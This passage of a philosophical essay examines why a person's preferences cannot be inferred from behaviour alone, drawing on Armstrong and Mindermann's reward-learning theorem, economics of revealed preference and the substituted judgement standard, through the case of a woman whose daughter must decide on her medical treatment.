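Recent work on the ratings behind language models has run into a similar problem. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes a rater's choice between two replies with three quantities: how much better one reply is for her, how much attention she pays to the difference, and any default leaning towards one reply. If q is the probability that she picks reply A over reply B, then

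log(q / (1 − q)) = attention × (reward of A − reward of B) + default.

Suppose she picks A 73% of the time, which makes the left-hand side about 1. She may value A more by 1 point and choose with full attention (a value of 1) and no default. Or she may value B more by 1 point and choose with the same attention but a default of 2 in favour of A. Both accounts predict 73%, so more choices of the same kind will not show which is correct.

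### How costly a wrong guess could be

Perhaps Marta could choose cautiously, so that she does reasonably well whatever her mother wanted. There is a limit to how far this can work. Let V(h, R) be the total reward that Marta's course of action h would bring if R were Elena's true reward function. The *regret* of h is the amount by which it falls short of the best course of action:

Reg(h, R) = max V(k, R) − V(h, R),

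where k ranges over everything that Marta could do. Tom Everitt and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), proved a bound that Armstrong and Mindermann apply to this case. If nothing is known about R, then for every h

worst regret of h ≥ ½ × worst regret of any course of action.

The proof rests on the fact that if R is possible, so is −R, which turns everything good into something equally bad. The best course of action under −R is the worst one under R. Adding the two regrets of h therefore gives

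Reg(h, R) + Reg(h, −R) = [max V(k, R) − V(h, R)] + [V(h, R) − min V(k, R)] = max V(k, R) − min V(k, R).

For the R with the largest gap between the best and worst courses of action, the right-hand side is the greatest regret anyone could have. The two regrets on the left add up to this, so at least one of them must be half of it or more.

Suppose treatment has a reward of 1 and refusal −1, or the reverse. If Marta picks either one, her regret may be 2, the maximum. If she tosses a coin, her expected regret is 1 in both cases. So someone who relies on behaviour alone, with no assumptions about rationality, can't guarantee a better result than a coin toss.

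*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a related limit on inferring a person's preferred action from an archive of her past. Two possible worlds could produce the same archive even though she prefers treatment in one and refusal in the other. A procedure that uses only the archive has the same chance of answering "treatment" in both worlds, and the same chance of answering "refusal". These two chances cannot add up to more than 1, so the procedure is wrong at least half the time in at least one of the worlds. A longer archive of the same kind does not help. A direct and reliable statement of her preference would help, but there is no such statement in a case the archive does not cover.

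### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Scientists constantly face several theories that fit the same data, and they often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) finds no evident reason why simplicity should guide practical decisions, and it quotes the economist Milton Friedman, who granted that a choice between equally well-supported hypotheses "must to some extent be arbitrary". Still, simplicity would rule out many bizarre planners, such as one that is rational on weekdays and perverse on Sundays, because they take longer to describe than a planner that is always rational.

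Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. They then show that some of the simplest pairs are useless. They call these pairs *degenerate*, and there are three:

- The *indifferent* pair has a reward of 0 for everything. Its planner ignores rewards and simply produces π.
- The *greedy* pair has a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. Its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
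- The *anti-greedy* pair has a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. Its planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A fourth construction works for any pair at all. Reverse the sign of every reward, and replace the planner p with a planner −p that reverses the signs back before it starts, so that −p(R) = p(−R). The two reversals cancel:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

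If a person's behaviour fits a sensible account of her preferences and rationality, it also fits an account in which she wants the exact opposite and is just as systematically bad at getting what she wants.

Perhaps the woman who eats when she is hungry and leaves when she is full wants to eat less, but gives in whenever she is hungry. The next table lists this explanation, its sign-flipped version and the three degenerate pairs.

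| Explanation | Hungry, eat | Hungry, leave | Full, eat | Full, leave | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Eats when hungry and leaves when full, whatever the rewards |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Takes the higher reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Takes the lower reward |
| Wants to eat less but gives in | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Eats when hungry, whatever the rewards; takes the higher reward when full |
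| Wants to eat more (sign-flipped) | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | Eats when hungry, whatever the rewards; takes the lower reward when full |

Every row gives the same policy. When she is hungry, the greedy planner compares 1 with 0 and eats. The anti-greedy planner compares −1 with 0, takes the lower number and also eats. In the last two rows, she eats because hunger overrides her wishes. When she is full, the woman who wants to eat less compares 0 with 1, takes the higher number and leaves. The woman who wants to eat more compares 0 with −1, takes the lower number and also leaves.

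A friend who wanted to help would need to know which explanation is true. If the greedy explanation is true, he should cook her dinner. If she wants to eat less but gives in, he should keep food out of her sight. If the sign-flipped explanation is true, he should press a second helping on her. The greedy explanation seems natural for one meal, since plenty of people eat because they want to, but it is absurd for a whole life, because it implies that she wanted everything she ever did, including writing down the wrong date for the concert. The anti-greedy explanation implies that everything she ever did was a mistake.

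Serving her the food that never fills anyone would not help this time. It would add new situations to the table, but we could extend all five explanations to cover whatever she does in them. This is why Armstrong and Mindermann say that watching a person in more environments cannot resolve the ambiguity, although it can if we know that she is rational.

### How the proof measures simplicity

The length of a program depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the true explanation of Elena's behaviour and every other explanation takes millions of symbols. The true explanation would then be the simplest, but only because the language's inventor made it so. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages with a condition on the length of the program needed to convert one explanation into another.

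Let K(p, R) be the length of the shortest program for a pair in a given language. There are four conversions. F₁, F₂ and F₃ turn any pair into the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs for the same policy, and F₄ reverses the signs. The language is *c-reasonable* if none of these conversions ever lengthens the shortest program by more than c:

K(Fᵢ(p, R)) − K(p, R) ≤ c for every pair (p, R) and every conversion Fᵢ.

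In ordinary programming languages the conversions are short. The greedy planner, for example, needs only a loop that compares the rewards of the available actions and keeps the best one. How small c must be remains a matter of judgement, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general.

Their Proposition 7 holds that in a c-reasonable language, all three degenerate pairs are within c of the simplest pair compatible with the policy. To prove it, start with the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is. Feed its reward function to its planner, and the result is π. Then build the indifferent pair from π. The condition on the language guarantees that this whole conversion adds at most c, so

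K(indifferent pair) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c.

The same argument works for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. If the simplest explanation of Elena's behaviour took a million bits and c were 1,000, each degenerate explanation would take at most 1,001,000 bits.

Proposition 8 states that the complexities of a pair and its sign-flipped version differ by at most c. The conversion F₄ turns the first into the second and adds at most c to the complexity. Applying F₄ again restores the original pair, so the reverse conversion also adds at most c.

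Neither proposition shows that the pairs are exactly equally simple. The usual way to turn simplicity into probability halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit in its description, so a difference of ten bits would make one explanation about a thousand times more likely than the other. Two extra minus signs might add about ten bits. But it would be strange to conclude from this that Elena wanted to live, because the difference would come from how a programming language handles minus signs, which has nothing to do with her.

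Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that penalising programs for long running times does not remove the degenerate pairs. Limiting only the reward function's complexity fails because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function, and limiting only the planner's complexity fails because the greedy planner is about as simple as planners get. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but probably not mixtures of them, such as an explanation that is indifferent when the woman is hungry and greedy when she is full.

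### Whether sensible explanations are more complex

The propositions show that simplicity cannot reliably separate a sensible explanation from degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is considerably *more* complex than the degenerate ones, so Occam's razor would favour the wrong answer. They describe their arguments for this as mostly qualitative. A proof would need an exact definition of a sensible explanation, and finding one would nearly solve the original problem.

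One of their arguments is that human biases are intricate. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A full account of someone's planner would have to specify how strong this effect is for her, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This argument proves little on its own, because the policy already includes everything she would pay under every condition, so the degenerate pairs have to encode the same details.

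Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation of behaviour needs information that the policy lacks, because people disagree about which behaviour counts as a mistake. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of the questions can also change how people assess their own values. If the verdict on the same behaviour depends on who is judging and when, then it contains information about the judge as well as the person judged.

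This is a better argument, though it doesn't establish how much extra information a verdict needs. Settling a few contested questions about rationality might take only a few hundred bits, which could be less than c. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule for centuries without agreeing on one. That is some evidence that no simple rule exists, but some short proofs were also found only after centuries of searching.

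Much of the result holds even if the conjecture is false. A sensible explanation would then be among the simplest, but so would the three degenerate ones (Proposition 7) and its exact opposite (Proposition 8). An observer with only the policy and a preference for simplicity would still have no good reason to choose the sensible explanation.

### Knowing everything Elena would do

More data about Elena's choices would not solve Marta's problem. Nobody saw what Elena would do in this case, because she never faced it, but the theorem holds even if the observer knows her whole policy. A policy covers every situation, including situations that never occur, and the description of a situation can include the person's whole history. Elena's policy therefore includes what she would do if she woke for an hour, heard the truth about the treatment and had to decide.

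Suppose Marta could look up this entry and found that her mother would refuse. Elena might refuse because she would prefer death to a life in which she did not know Daniel. She might just as well prefer to live, and refuse because the horror of forgetting him overwhelmed her. The two explanations can be the same for everything else in her life and differ only in whether refusing in that hour would be a mistake. Marta should let her mother die if she accepts the first explanation, but should probably consent to the treatment if she accepts the second.

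The theorem also makes the observer's task easier by assuming that a person can compare any two options, since a reward function gives every action a number. Real people have gaps in their preferences. Elena's policy would specify what she does about the treatment even if she had no preference about it, because someone who has to choose will do something.

The theorem concerns what an observer can infer from behaviour, so there may still be a fact about what Elena wants, even if it can't be inferred from her actions. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that looking at how a person reasons, as well as what she does, might help distinguish a poker player who wants money from one who wants to lose.

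The result is more damaging to the view that preferences simply *are* patterns of behaviour. The pattern in the eating example fits a woman who wants to eat less just as well as a woman who wants to eat more, so the pattern alone cannot make either description true. Insisting that people always want whatever they choose amounts to adopting the greedy explanation, which implies that Elena wanted to miss the concert.

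In practice we rarely hesitate over such cases. Marta would never have thought that her mother wanted to miss the concert, and others would have agreed. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some *normative assumptions*, premises about what a person wants or what counts as a mistake that do not come from observation alone. Marta relies on one if she decides that an hour of horror is a worse guide to her mother's wishes than a year of reflection. She may be right, but even a complete record of what her mother would do in that hour and after that year would not show which to trust.

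## Whether normative assumptions can be avoided, and what follows if not

Marta needed a normative assumption even to conclude that her mother, Elena, had not wanted to miss the concert. Perhaps she could replace such assumptions with better evidence, such as a scan of Elena's brain or a large study of how people make mistakes. If she can't, one might conclude that there was never a fact about what Elena wanted.

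### How an assumption breaks a tie

In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) gives three examples of normative assumptions: that people are at least weakly rational, that they often don't think of courses of action they have never seen before, and that anchoring is a bias. Anchoring is the tendency to offer more for something after hearing a high but irrelevant number, like the social security digits in Ariely's experiment.

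A little probability shows why no amount of watching can replace the assumption of weak rationality. Take a sensible explanation of Elena's behaviour, (p, R), and its sign-flipped version, (−p, −R), in which she wants the exact opposite. Both predict her policy π with certainty, so by Bayes' rule

P(p, R | π) / P(−p, −R | π) = P(p, R) / P(−p, −R).

The odds between the two explanations are the same before anyone watches Elena (the right-hand side) and after someone has seen everything she would ever do (the left-hand side). So anyone who ends up confident in the sensible explanation must have favoured it from the start.

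An assumption can settle what someone wants without settling how rational she is. In Armstrong's post on regret, *Normative assumptions*, a person receives either a sword or an iPhone at random. She says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the iPhone. If we assume that people express regret accurately, she prefers the sword. But she could still be thoroughly irrational, since she may have tried to lie about her preference and failed. The assumption also needs exceptions, because people hide their disappointment from a relative who has given them a present. And it would hardly help with Elena, because after the decision she would be either dead or unable to remember what she had lost.

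In a companion post, also titled *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong considers why almost everyone calls anchoring a bias. He compares three cases in which people offer more for a product: after hearing a high random number, when the seller compliments rather than insults them, and when the seller does so in an exchange they know will be broadcast to the world. In each case, something other than the product changes the offer. Yet Armstrong would call the response to the random number a bias and the response to the public insult perfectly rational, with the private insult somewhere in between. He concludes that rationality is mainly a theory about what shouldn't matter.

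### Why Alice called

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a hand of poker. Alice holds two kings, and the five cards she shares with Bob are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is one of the 990 pairs he could have, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can call, which means matching his bet and comparing hands, or fold and let him take the money.

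She may simply want to win money. Or she may want Bob, and hope to flatter him by letting him win big. In this hand, the two motives are exact opposites:

| What Alice wants | If she expects the better hand | If she expects the worse hand |
|---|---|---|
| To win money | Calls | Folds |
| To lose to Bob | Folds | Calls |

Suppose Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. Either she wants money and trusts the odds, or she wants to lose and takes Bob's confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Neither explanation makes her irrational, so the example is more realistic than one about a woman who is bad at everything she attempts.

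We could look for more evidence of what Alice wants by watching how she responds when Bob flirts with her, what she tells her closest friends, or what she does after glimpsing his cards. Armstrong accepts in *Figuring out what Alice wants* that this would normally settle the matter, but only because we already assume a great deal about how people behave when they want love or money. Without those assumptions, her behaviour alone could not rule out that she wants Bob but acts exactly like a money-lover her whole life, though that would make her a very strange human being.

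### Looking inside the head

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that the way Alice reaches her decision might reveal more than the decision does. They write two short programs that she might be running. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* one half. Both programs call in this hand, but it seems clear that Alice wants money if she is running the first and wants Bob if she is running the second.

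It seems clear, however, because Armstrong and Mindermann labelled one of the variables as the probability of winning, and brains have no such labels. In *Figuring out what Alice wants part II*, Armstrong imagines that a component of Alice's mind has a higher output when Bob looks confident, and that Alice folds when the output is high. If the component estimates the strength of Bob's hand, she is folding to save money. But if she thinks Bob is a skilled bluffer, a high output means she expects him to have a *weak* hand, so she is folding to lose.

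Armstrong answers by looking at how the component behaves over time. If it corrects itself in the right direction whenever Bob shows his cards, and also responds to the strength of Alice's own hand, we can reasonably call it an estimate of who will win. A component that learns badly may still be identifiable by its connections to other parts of her mind. In the word game Codenames, Bob might say "aquatic" to make Alice pick "dolphin", and she might pick "New York" because she has a very inaccurate idea of how he associates words. We can still say that she was trying to win if that idea belongs to a larger part of her mind that she uses whenever she thinks about Bob.

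This is a sensible way to interpret a brain, but it still assumes something about which inner states count as wants. In the discussion below *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong says he assumes the judgements of better and worse in a person's mental models correspond to her real preferences. A critic points out that anyone who imagines another person also has a model of *that* person's wants. Marta's brain contains a model of what Elena would like, and a neuroscientist would have to distinguish it from Marta's own wants.

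Evidence from inside the brain can make the remaining assumptions much less contentious. The assumption that a component which learns about Bob's cards represents those cards is easier to accept than a guess about Alice's motives based on one call. But a perfect map of Elena's brain might show that she loves Daniel and dreads being a burden without containing any ranking of treatment and refusal.

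### Learning a person's biases from data

Another approach is to learn people's biases and correct for them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. She underestimated the work, but a program that assumes she is merely impatient might conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

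Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner with a neural network, using simulated people who moved around a grid. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar situations. This did not rule out the sign-flipped explanation, because a person can defeat her own goals just as consistently as she can pursue them. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what she wants in some tasks.

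The results showed that learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned less accurately than an exact method, and the resulting loss was much larger than the gain. A better network might reduce that loss, but it would not remove the need for the added assumptions.

More recently, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* how much depends on the choice of assumption. They study an observer watching someone who is still discovering what she likes, such as a film viewer trying different genres. Suppose first that she is a *no-regret* learner, meaning that the average amount by which her choices fall short of the best one shrinks to zero over time. The observer can do nearly as well as she does by copying her last choice, but he can't generally learn how she feels about anything else. If she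 watches only thrillers, she may love thrillers and dislike everything else, or she may like all films equally.

He can learn more if she chooses better options more often than worse ones according to a fixed formula, known as *Boltzmann rationality*. With two options A and B, the difference in their rewards is

R(A) − R(B) = (1/β) × log(frequency of A / frequency of B),

once her own estimates have settled down. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If she picks A 73% of the time, A is better for her by about 1 point when β is 1, but by only half a point when β is 2. If β were −1, she would prefer B and tend to choose against her own interests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues exclude negative values of β from the start, which is the assumption that people are at least weakly rational in mathematical form.

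An assumption about attention can matter just as much. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* shows that if raters have no default leaning, the reply they choose more often is the better one, though how much better remains unknown. A wrong assumption can reverse the ranking, and collecting more votes would not correct the error. Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. A wins both of its comparisons, but the standard model, which assumes equal attention to every pair, ranks B first because B beats C by so much.

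None of these methods was designed for someone like Elena, who can't learn by repeated experience whether to lose ten years of memory. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' learner receives a reward after each choice and gradually improves, and their guarantee for the Boltzmann learner holds only after that learner has tried every option.

### How people interpret one another

People read one another's wishes without any of this machinery, and they often agree about them. Armstrong therefore calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he proposes extracting the assumptions people already share instead of deriving them from first principles. A critic replied that those assumptions are as hard to identify as the preferences themselves, since they too underlie behaviour. Armstrong agreed that extracting them was no easier, but did not think either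 task impossible.

Two years later, in *Learning human preferences*, he described an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. In the optimistic one, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences are enough for an algorithm to interpret psychology papers and novels and learn the rest from them. In the pessimistic one, the algorithm needs to understand preferences before it can learn about them from the papers. Without that understanding, it can only treat the writing of the papers as more human behaviour to predict.

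Philosophers of language had already faced a similar circular problem. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Donald Davidson asked how we can understand a speaker whose language we don't know. What she says depends on both what she believes and what her words mean, so we have to work out the two together, much as an observer has to work out a planner and a reward function together. Davidson's solution was a principle of *charity*, by which the interpreter treats the speaker as mostly consistent and mostly right by the interpreter's own standards.

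David Lewis extended the problem to desires in a 1974 paper with the same title. He asked how all the physical facts about a man named Karl determine Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. He required, among other things, that the interpretation make Karl rational and give him beliefs and desires that make sense given the life he has led. Lewis thought that such charitable constraints help determine what it *is* for Karl to want something, and are not just a way of guessing what he wants.

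The principle of charity easily rules out the interpretations that Elena wanted to miss the concert or wanted the opposite of everything she pursued. It helps less with the imagined hour in which she wakes and refuses treatment, because her refusal would be sensible in such a terrible position whether it came from a considered preference for death or a moment of panic.

Agreement between interpreters may also come partly from their upbringing. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats rationality as a norm that people learn from their society, and preferences as products of social life instead of fixed causes of behaviour. Its main argument is that this single mechanism can reproduce everything that theories of reward explain. We should be cautious about that argument because, as degenerate planners show, it is easy to fit all the behaviour. But if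 the theory is right, our shared verdict on anchoring shows that we learned the same norm, and is weaker evidence that we all detected the same hidden preference.

### What economists assume about choices

The same problem arises in economics. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, argue that choices cannot reveal what is good for someone even if she is perfectly rational. She might be happiest with an unavoidable painful death, yet choose cake over death whenever she has the choice. Offering her a choice between having options and having none would not reveal this, because that offer is itself a choice. We dismiss this possibility using a common-sense assumption that does not come from her choices.

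Elena's case contains a more serious version of this absurd example. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, note that economists usually assume a person ranks options the same way whether she chooses or someone else chooses for her. But if the doctors asked Elena directly, she might refuse because accepting would feel like asking her children to look after her, and yet she might be glad if Marta consented without asking her.

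Kőszegi and Rabin are optimistic about what reasonable assumptions can achieve. Suppose that after three heads in a row, a gambler chooses a bet paying $85 for heads and $120 for tails over one paying $120 for heads and $90 for tails. After three tails she does the reverse. If she doesn't care about the coin itself, she must believe that the other side is "due", an error known as the gambler's fallacy.

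This mistake can then reveal what she wants, even when it leads her to choose a bad bet. Suppose that after three heads she prefers a bet that gives her four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to one that gives her five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. She expects tails and is willing to give up a piece of fruit to get oranges, so she likes oranges more than apples. The bet is bad for her because the coin is fair and she could have had five pieces of fruit either way.

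Someone defending her rationality could say that she enjoys betting on tails after heads. Kőszegi and Rabin admit that choices cannot disprove this. They prefer to explain her bets by the gambler's fallacy because that explanation makes psychological sense and helps to predict what she will do elsewhere. They also deny imposing their own values on her, because they infer her liking for oranges from her own behaviour. Their argument is largely convincing for coins, where we can compare her beliefs with the true odds, but we have no such standard for how strongly Elena should react to the thought of forgetting her husband.

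Bernheim tries to avoid assumptions about hidden objectives by proposing a welfare criterion based directly on people's choices. But the claim that we should respect choices is itself a normative assumption. His earlier rule with Rangel also required someone to decide which choices to exclude. And Elena never made a choice about memory loss that such a criterion could use.

### From "cannot be inferred" to "does not exist"

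So far, every method of inferring wants has needed some normative assumption. It may seem to follow that there is no fact about what a person wants until someone chooses the assumptions. Applied to Elena, the argument would be:

1. Her complete behaviour fits one explanation on which she prefers treatment and another on which she prefers refusal.
2. Only her behaviour could make either preference real.
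3. No rule for reading preferences from behaviour is more correct than its rivals.
4. Therefore, nothing makes it true that she prefers treatment or that she prefers refusal.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem supports only the claim about what fits her behaviour. Their model assumes that a person has a reward function and a planner, so it can hardly prove that she has neither.

The argument therefore needs the premise that only behaviour could make a preference real, which is much harder to defend. Two poker players might act identically all their lives while one hoped to win each hand and the other hoped to lose. A player's hope could be a real state of her brain even if it never affected what she did, and it would certainly affect how she felt when an opponent turned over his cards.

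Someone who accepts that premise still needs to reject every privileged rule for interpreting behaviour. If charity is part of what it means to want something, behaviour and charity together could determine a preference that behaviour alone does not.

The argument also proves too much. It doesn't depend on the treatment being new to Elena, so it would equally show that she had no preference for a sober surgeon. If we think she did, we must reject a premise. We would then need a different reason to think she has no preference about the treatment, such as a gap in her own ranking.

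Someone who believes in a *hidden fact* rejects the premise about behaviour. On this view, Elena's preference is a state of her mind, and Marta's assumptions are guesses about it that may be wrong. This fits how we usually talk about people who conceal what they want. If the state exists, Marta has something to discover, but the view does not guarantee that someone who has never considered the treatment has such a state.

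Someone who thinks the *best interpretation* fixes the fact rejects the claim that all rules are equally good. Marta could then be wrong about her mother, because her opinion might not be part of the best interpretation of Elena's life. This view runs into difficulty when two interpretations tie for best. Lewis was confident that if all the known constraints ever allowed two perfect solutions, this would only show that we had missed a constraint. He offered this as a creed, without proof, and it is somewhat harder to accept in the case of a woman who might reasonably have accepted or refused.

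In his post on regret, Armstrong takes the third view, that there is *no fact before a choice of assumptions*. He says that because we cannot deduce normative assumptions from observations, they are part of the definition of a person's reward function, and so are not intrinsically correct or incorrect. A reader objected that this takes anti-realism for granted. The objection seems right, because the step from "we cannot deduce them" to "they are part of the definition" needs the same missing premises as the argument about Elena.

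The view may still be true, and it describes some disagreements well. If Marta and Daniel knew everything about Elena's mind and still disagreed about whether to trust her horror, they might be using different definitions of what she wants. The view is less plausible for the concert, because someone who insisted that Elena had wanted to miss it would seem to be wrong about her. Armstrong could reply that this person is using a bad definition by our own standards. He could add that some answers hold under every set of assumptions we would accept, much as Rawat and Rust report that some predictions hold even when the data fit several reward functions. Elena's preference for a sober surgeon surely holds under all of these assumptions, but her preference about the treatment may not.

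### Whether the missing premises are really normative

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's gap between *is* and *ought*, with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". The comparison is only partly right. What Elena wants is a psychological fact, so inferring it from her behaviour goes from one "is" to another. A detective also needs extra premises to infer a motive from a suspect's movements, but that doesn't make the motive an "ought". Hume's gap comes later, when someone concludes that Marta should consent to the treatment because Elena wants it.

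If the gap were purely Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", no further facts about Alice could close it, not even facts about her brain. But Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that the details of her algorithm could help show whether she wants money or Bob.

The comparison works better for the idea of a mistake. Calling Elena's horror a distortion means saying that she *should not* let it decide the matter, and no brain scan could establish that. Kőszegi and Rabin note in a footnote that if someone picks one of two options, no data could show whether she would have been happier picking the other from the same pair. They call premises that choices cannot confirm "choice-unobservable", a more neutral term that covers two different things.

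"Elena feared being a burden more than she feared death" is a descriptive claim about something unobserved. Whether it is true, false or indeterminate doesn't depend on what Marta assumes, and an old diary might provide evidence about it. "Her horror at forgetting Daniel should not count" is a normative claim. The assumption that people are at least weakly rational is partly descriptive and partly normative, because it predicts how people act but also relies on a standard of acting well.

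Elena may have had standards of her own, and what they were is also a fact about her. If she always distrusted decisions she made while frightened, Marta has a reason, independent of her own values, to discount Elena's horror. But if Elena never considered whether grief for a marriage is a fear to overcome or a reason to respect, Marta would have to decide that herself, even if she could read her mother's mind.

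## What the person would have chosen

Marta might not have to judge her mother's horror herself if she could work out what Elena would have chosen. Had Elena been able to choose, she would presumably have chosen something, and she would have decided how much her horror counted. On this proposal, what Elena wants is a *counterfactual* fact, one about what would have happened in circumstances that never arose.

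Hospitals and courts apply a version of this proposal, the substituted judgement standard, when they try to work out what a patient would have decided if competent. *The Substituted Judgment Standard* (Broström 2007) traces the rule to nineteenth-century cases in which relatives of a man who had lost his reason asked for a share of his surplus income. The courts had no simple legal way to grant this, so they asked whether he would have given them the money if he had been of sound mind. Sometimes they wanted evidence about that particular man, but at other times they asked only what any reasonable "lunatic" would do, which took hardly any evidence.

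### An unfinished description

Broström, Johansson and Nielsen argue in *What the patient would have decided* (2006) that the standard of what the patient would have chosen is indeterminate in its usual form, because "if she had been competent" does not specify how competent she is, or anything else about her outlook and circumstances when she decides. This objection is more basic than the usual one, that nobody can know what the patient would have chosen.

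Suppose Elena hears about the treatment from Marta after a good week. She and Daniel have just come back from the coast, and she has slept well. Marta sits on the bed and explains that her mother will lose ten years but will run her own life again, and that Daniel wants the chance to meet her a second time. Elena cries, then laughs, and says yes.

Now suppose Elena hears about it from a surgeon after a bad week, in which she has needed help with washing and has quarrelled with Marta about who will pay for it. The surgeon, whom she has never met, stands at the foot of the bed and explains that she will live but will not recognise her husband, and that her family will have to tell her what she has forgotten. She thinks of her children and says no.

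She is competent in both scenes, and nobody lies to her or pressures her. If she would answer differently in each, then what she would choose "if competent" depends on which scene somebody picks.

*A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* sets out several ways, considered by Broström, Johansson and Nielsen, to choose which version of the patient a proxy should imagine. He could imagine her as she was when last competent, but people often lose their judgement gradually, and Elena may have been feverish by then. He could imagine her at her most capable, which for Elena might have been at 45, before she met Daniel. He could ask what would be characteristic of her, but a man who was mildly depressed for most of his life might characteristically fail to decide at all. Or he could imagine her under ideal conditions, but then he would be following the choice of a woman who never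 existed, and it is hard to see how that respects the actual patient's autonomy.

The objection applies only when a person's choice would differ between reasonable versions of the circumstances in which they are asked. Elena would ask for a sober surgeon after a good week or a bad one, whoever asked her. Some questions about what she would have chosen therefore have a definite answer, even though the standard doesn't specify those circumstances.

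### Whether one of the two answers must be true

It is tempting to reply that Elena would have said *something*, so either "she would accept" or "she would refuse" must be true, even if nobody can find out which. Write A > C for "if A had happened, C would have happened". The reply then relies on a principle called *conditional excluded middle*:

(A > C) or (A > not-C).

Robert Stalnaker defended this principle and David Lewis rejected it. Both assess counterfactuals by looking at *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things might have been. For Stalnaker, A > C is true if C holds in the one world most like ours among those where A holds. Elena either accepts or refuses in that world, so one of the two statements is true. For Lewis, several worlds can tie as most like ours, and C has to hold in all of them. If the good-week and bad-week worlds tie, "she would accept" and "she would refuse"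 are both false. It is true only that she might accept and that she might refuse.

Stalnaker agreed that our standards of similarity often fail to single out one world. He proposed considering every acceptable way of breaking the tie. Whichever way we break it, one of the two statements is true, so "she would accept or she would refuse" is true. But neither half is true on every way of breaking the tie, so neither is definitely true. This has the same structure as the test for a determinate answer, with ways of breaking the tie in place of procedures. Stalnaker's view therefore gives little support to the idea that Marta had an answer to discover, even though he accepts the principle.

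The dispute could still matter to a hospital. Nagasawa (2008), in *Proxy Consent and Counterfactuals*, notes that on Lewis's theory, if a patient consents in some of the closest worlds and refuses in others, the claim that she would consent is false rather than indeterminate. In Elena's case, if the doctors may treat her only if she would accept, they must let her die. If instead they may withhold treatment only if she would refuse, they must treat her. The result depends on the rule's wording, even though Elena's wishes are the same in both cases.

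Perhaps there is no tie. The surgeon was on duty that day and Elena's last week was a bad one, so a world that keeps those facts is arguably closer to ours than a world that changes them. "She would refuse" may then be true even before Marta asks. But it is true partly because of the staff rota, so a counterfactual can have a definite answer that shows little about what the person cares about.

### Repairs that use possible worlds

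Philosophers first brought possible worlds into this debate to answer a different objection. Brother Joseph Fox, an 83-year-old member of a Catholic order, fell into a vegetative state during a hernia operation in 1979. He had said that doctors may withdraw a respirator only from a patient who is deeply unconscious and beyond hope. Edward Wierenga pointed out in 1983 that if Fox had been able to say whether he wanted the respirator, he would not have been deeply unconscious, so by his own principle he would have kept it. In the earlier case of Karen Quinlan, a judge had imagined her "miraculously lucid for an interval" before relapsing. Nagasawa replies that Fox, given such an interval, might have begged for the respirator in the hope of a second miracle.

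Nagasawa's solution, which resembles one by Deborah Barnbaum, separates the world in which the patient chooses from the world his choice is about. We imagine the nearest world in which Fox can consent and ask him what should happen to the unconscious Fox in ours. He can then apply his principle without contradiction, and he agrees to the withdrawal.

A healthy Elena could likewise consider the unconscious Elena in our world. This answers Wierenga's objection but doesn't remove the indeterminacy, since healthy people also have good and bad weeks.

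Nagasawa argues that even the repaired standard fails for people who have never been competent. John Storar was 52, had a mental age of about 18 months and was dying of bladder cancer. A trial judge ruled that he would have chosen to stop his blood transfusions. A higher court found the question unrealistic and cited an expert who had compared it to asking "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?" Nothing in Storar's life indicates which possible world to consult, and several may fit equally well. Elena's case falls between Storar's and Fox's. Her life provides far more evidence than Storar's, but unlike Fox, she never discussed a case like her own.

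### Asking a different question

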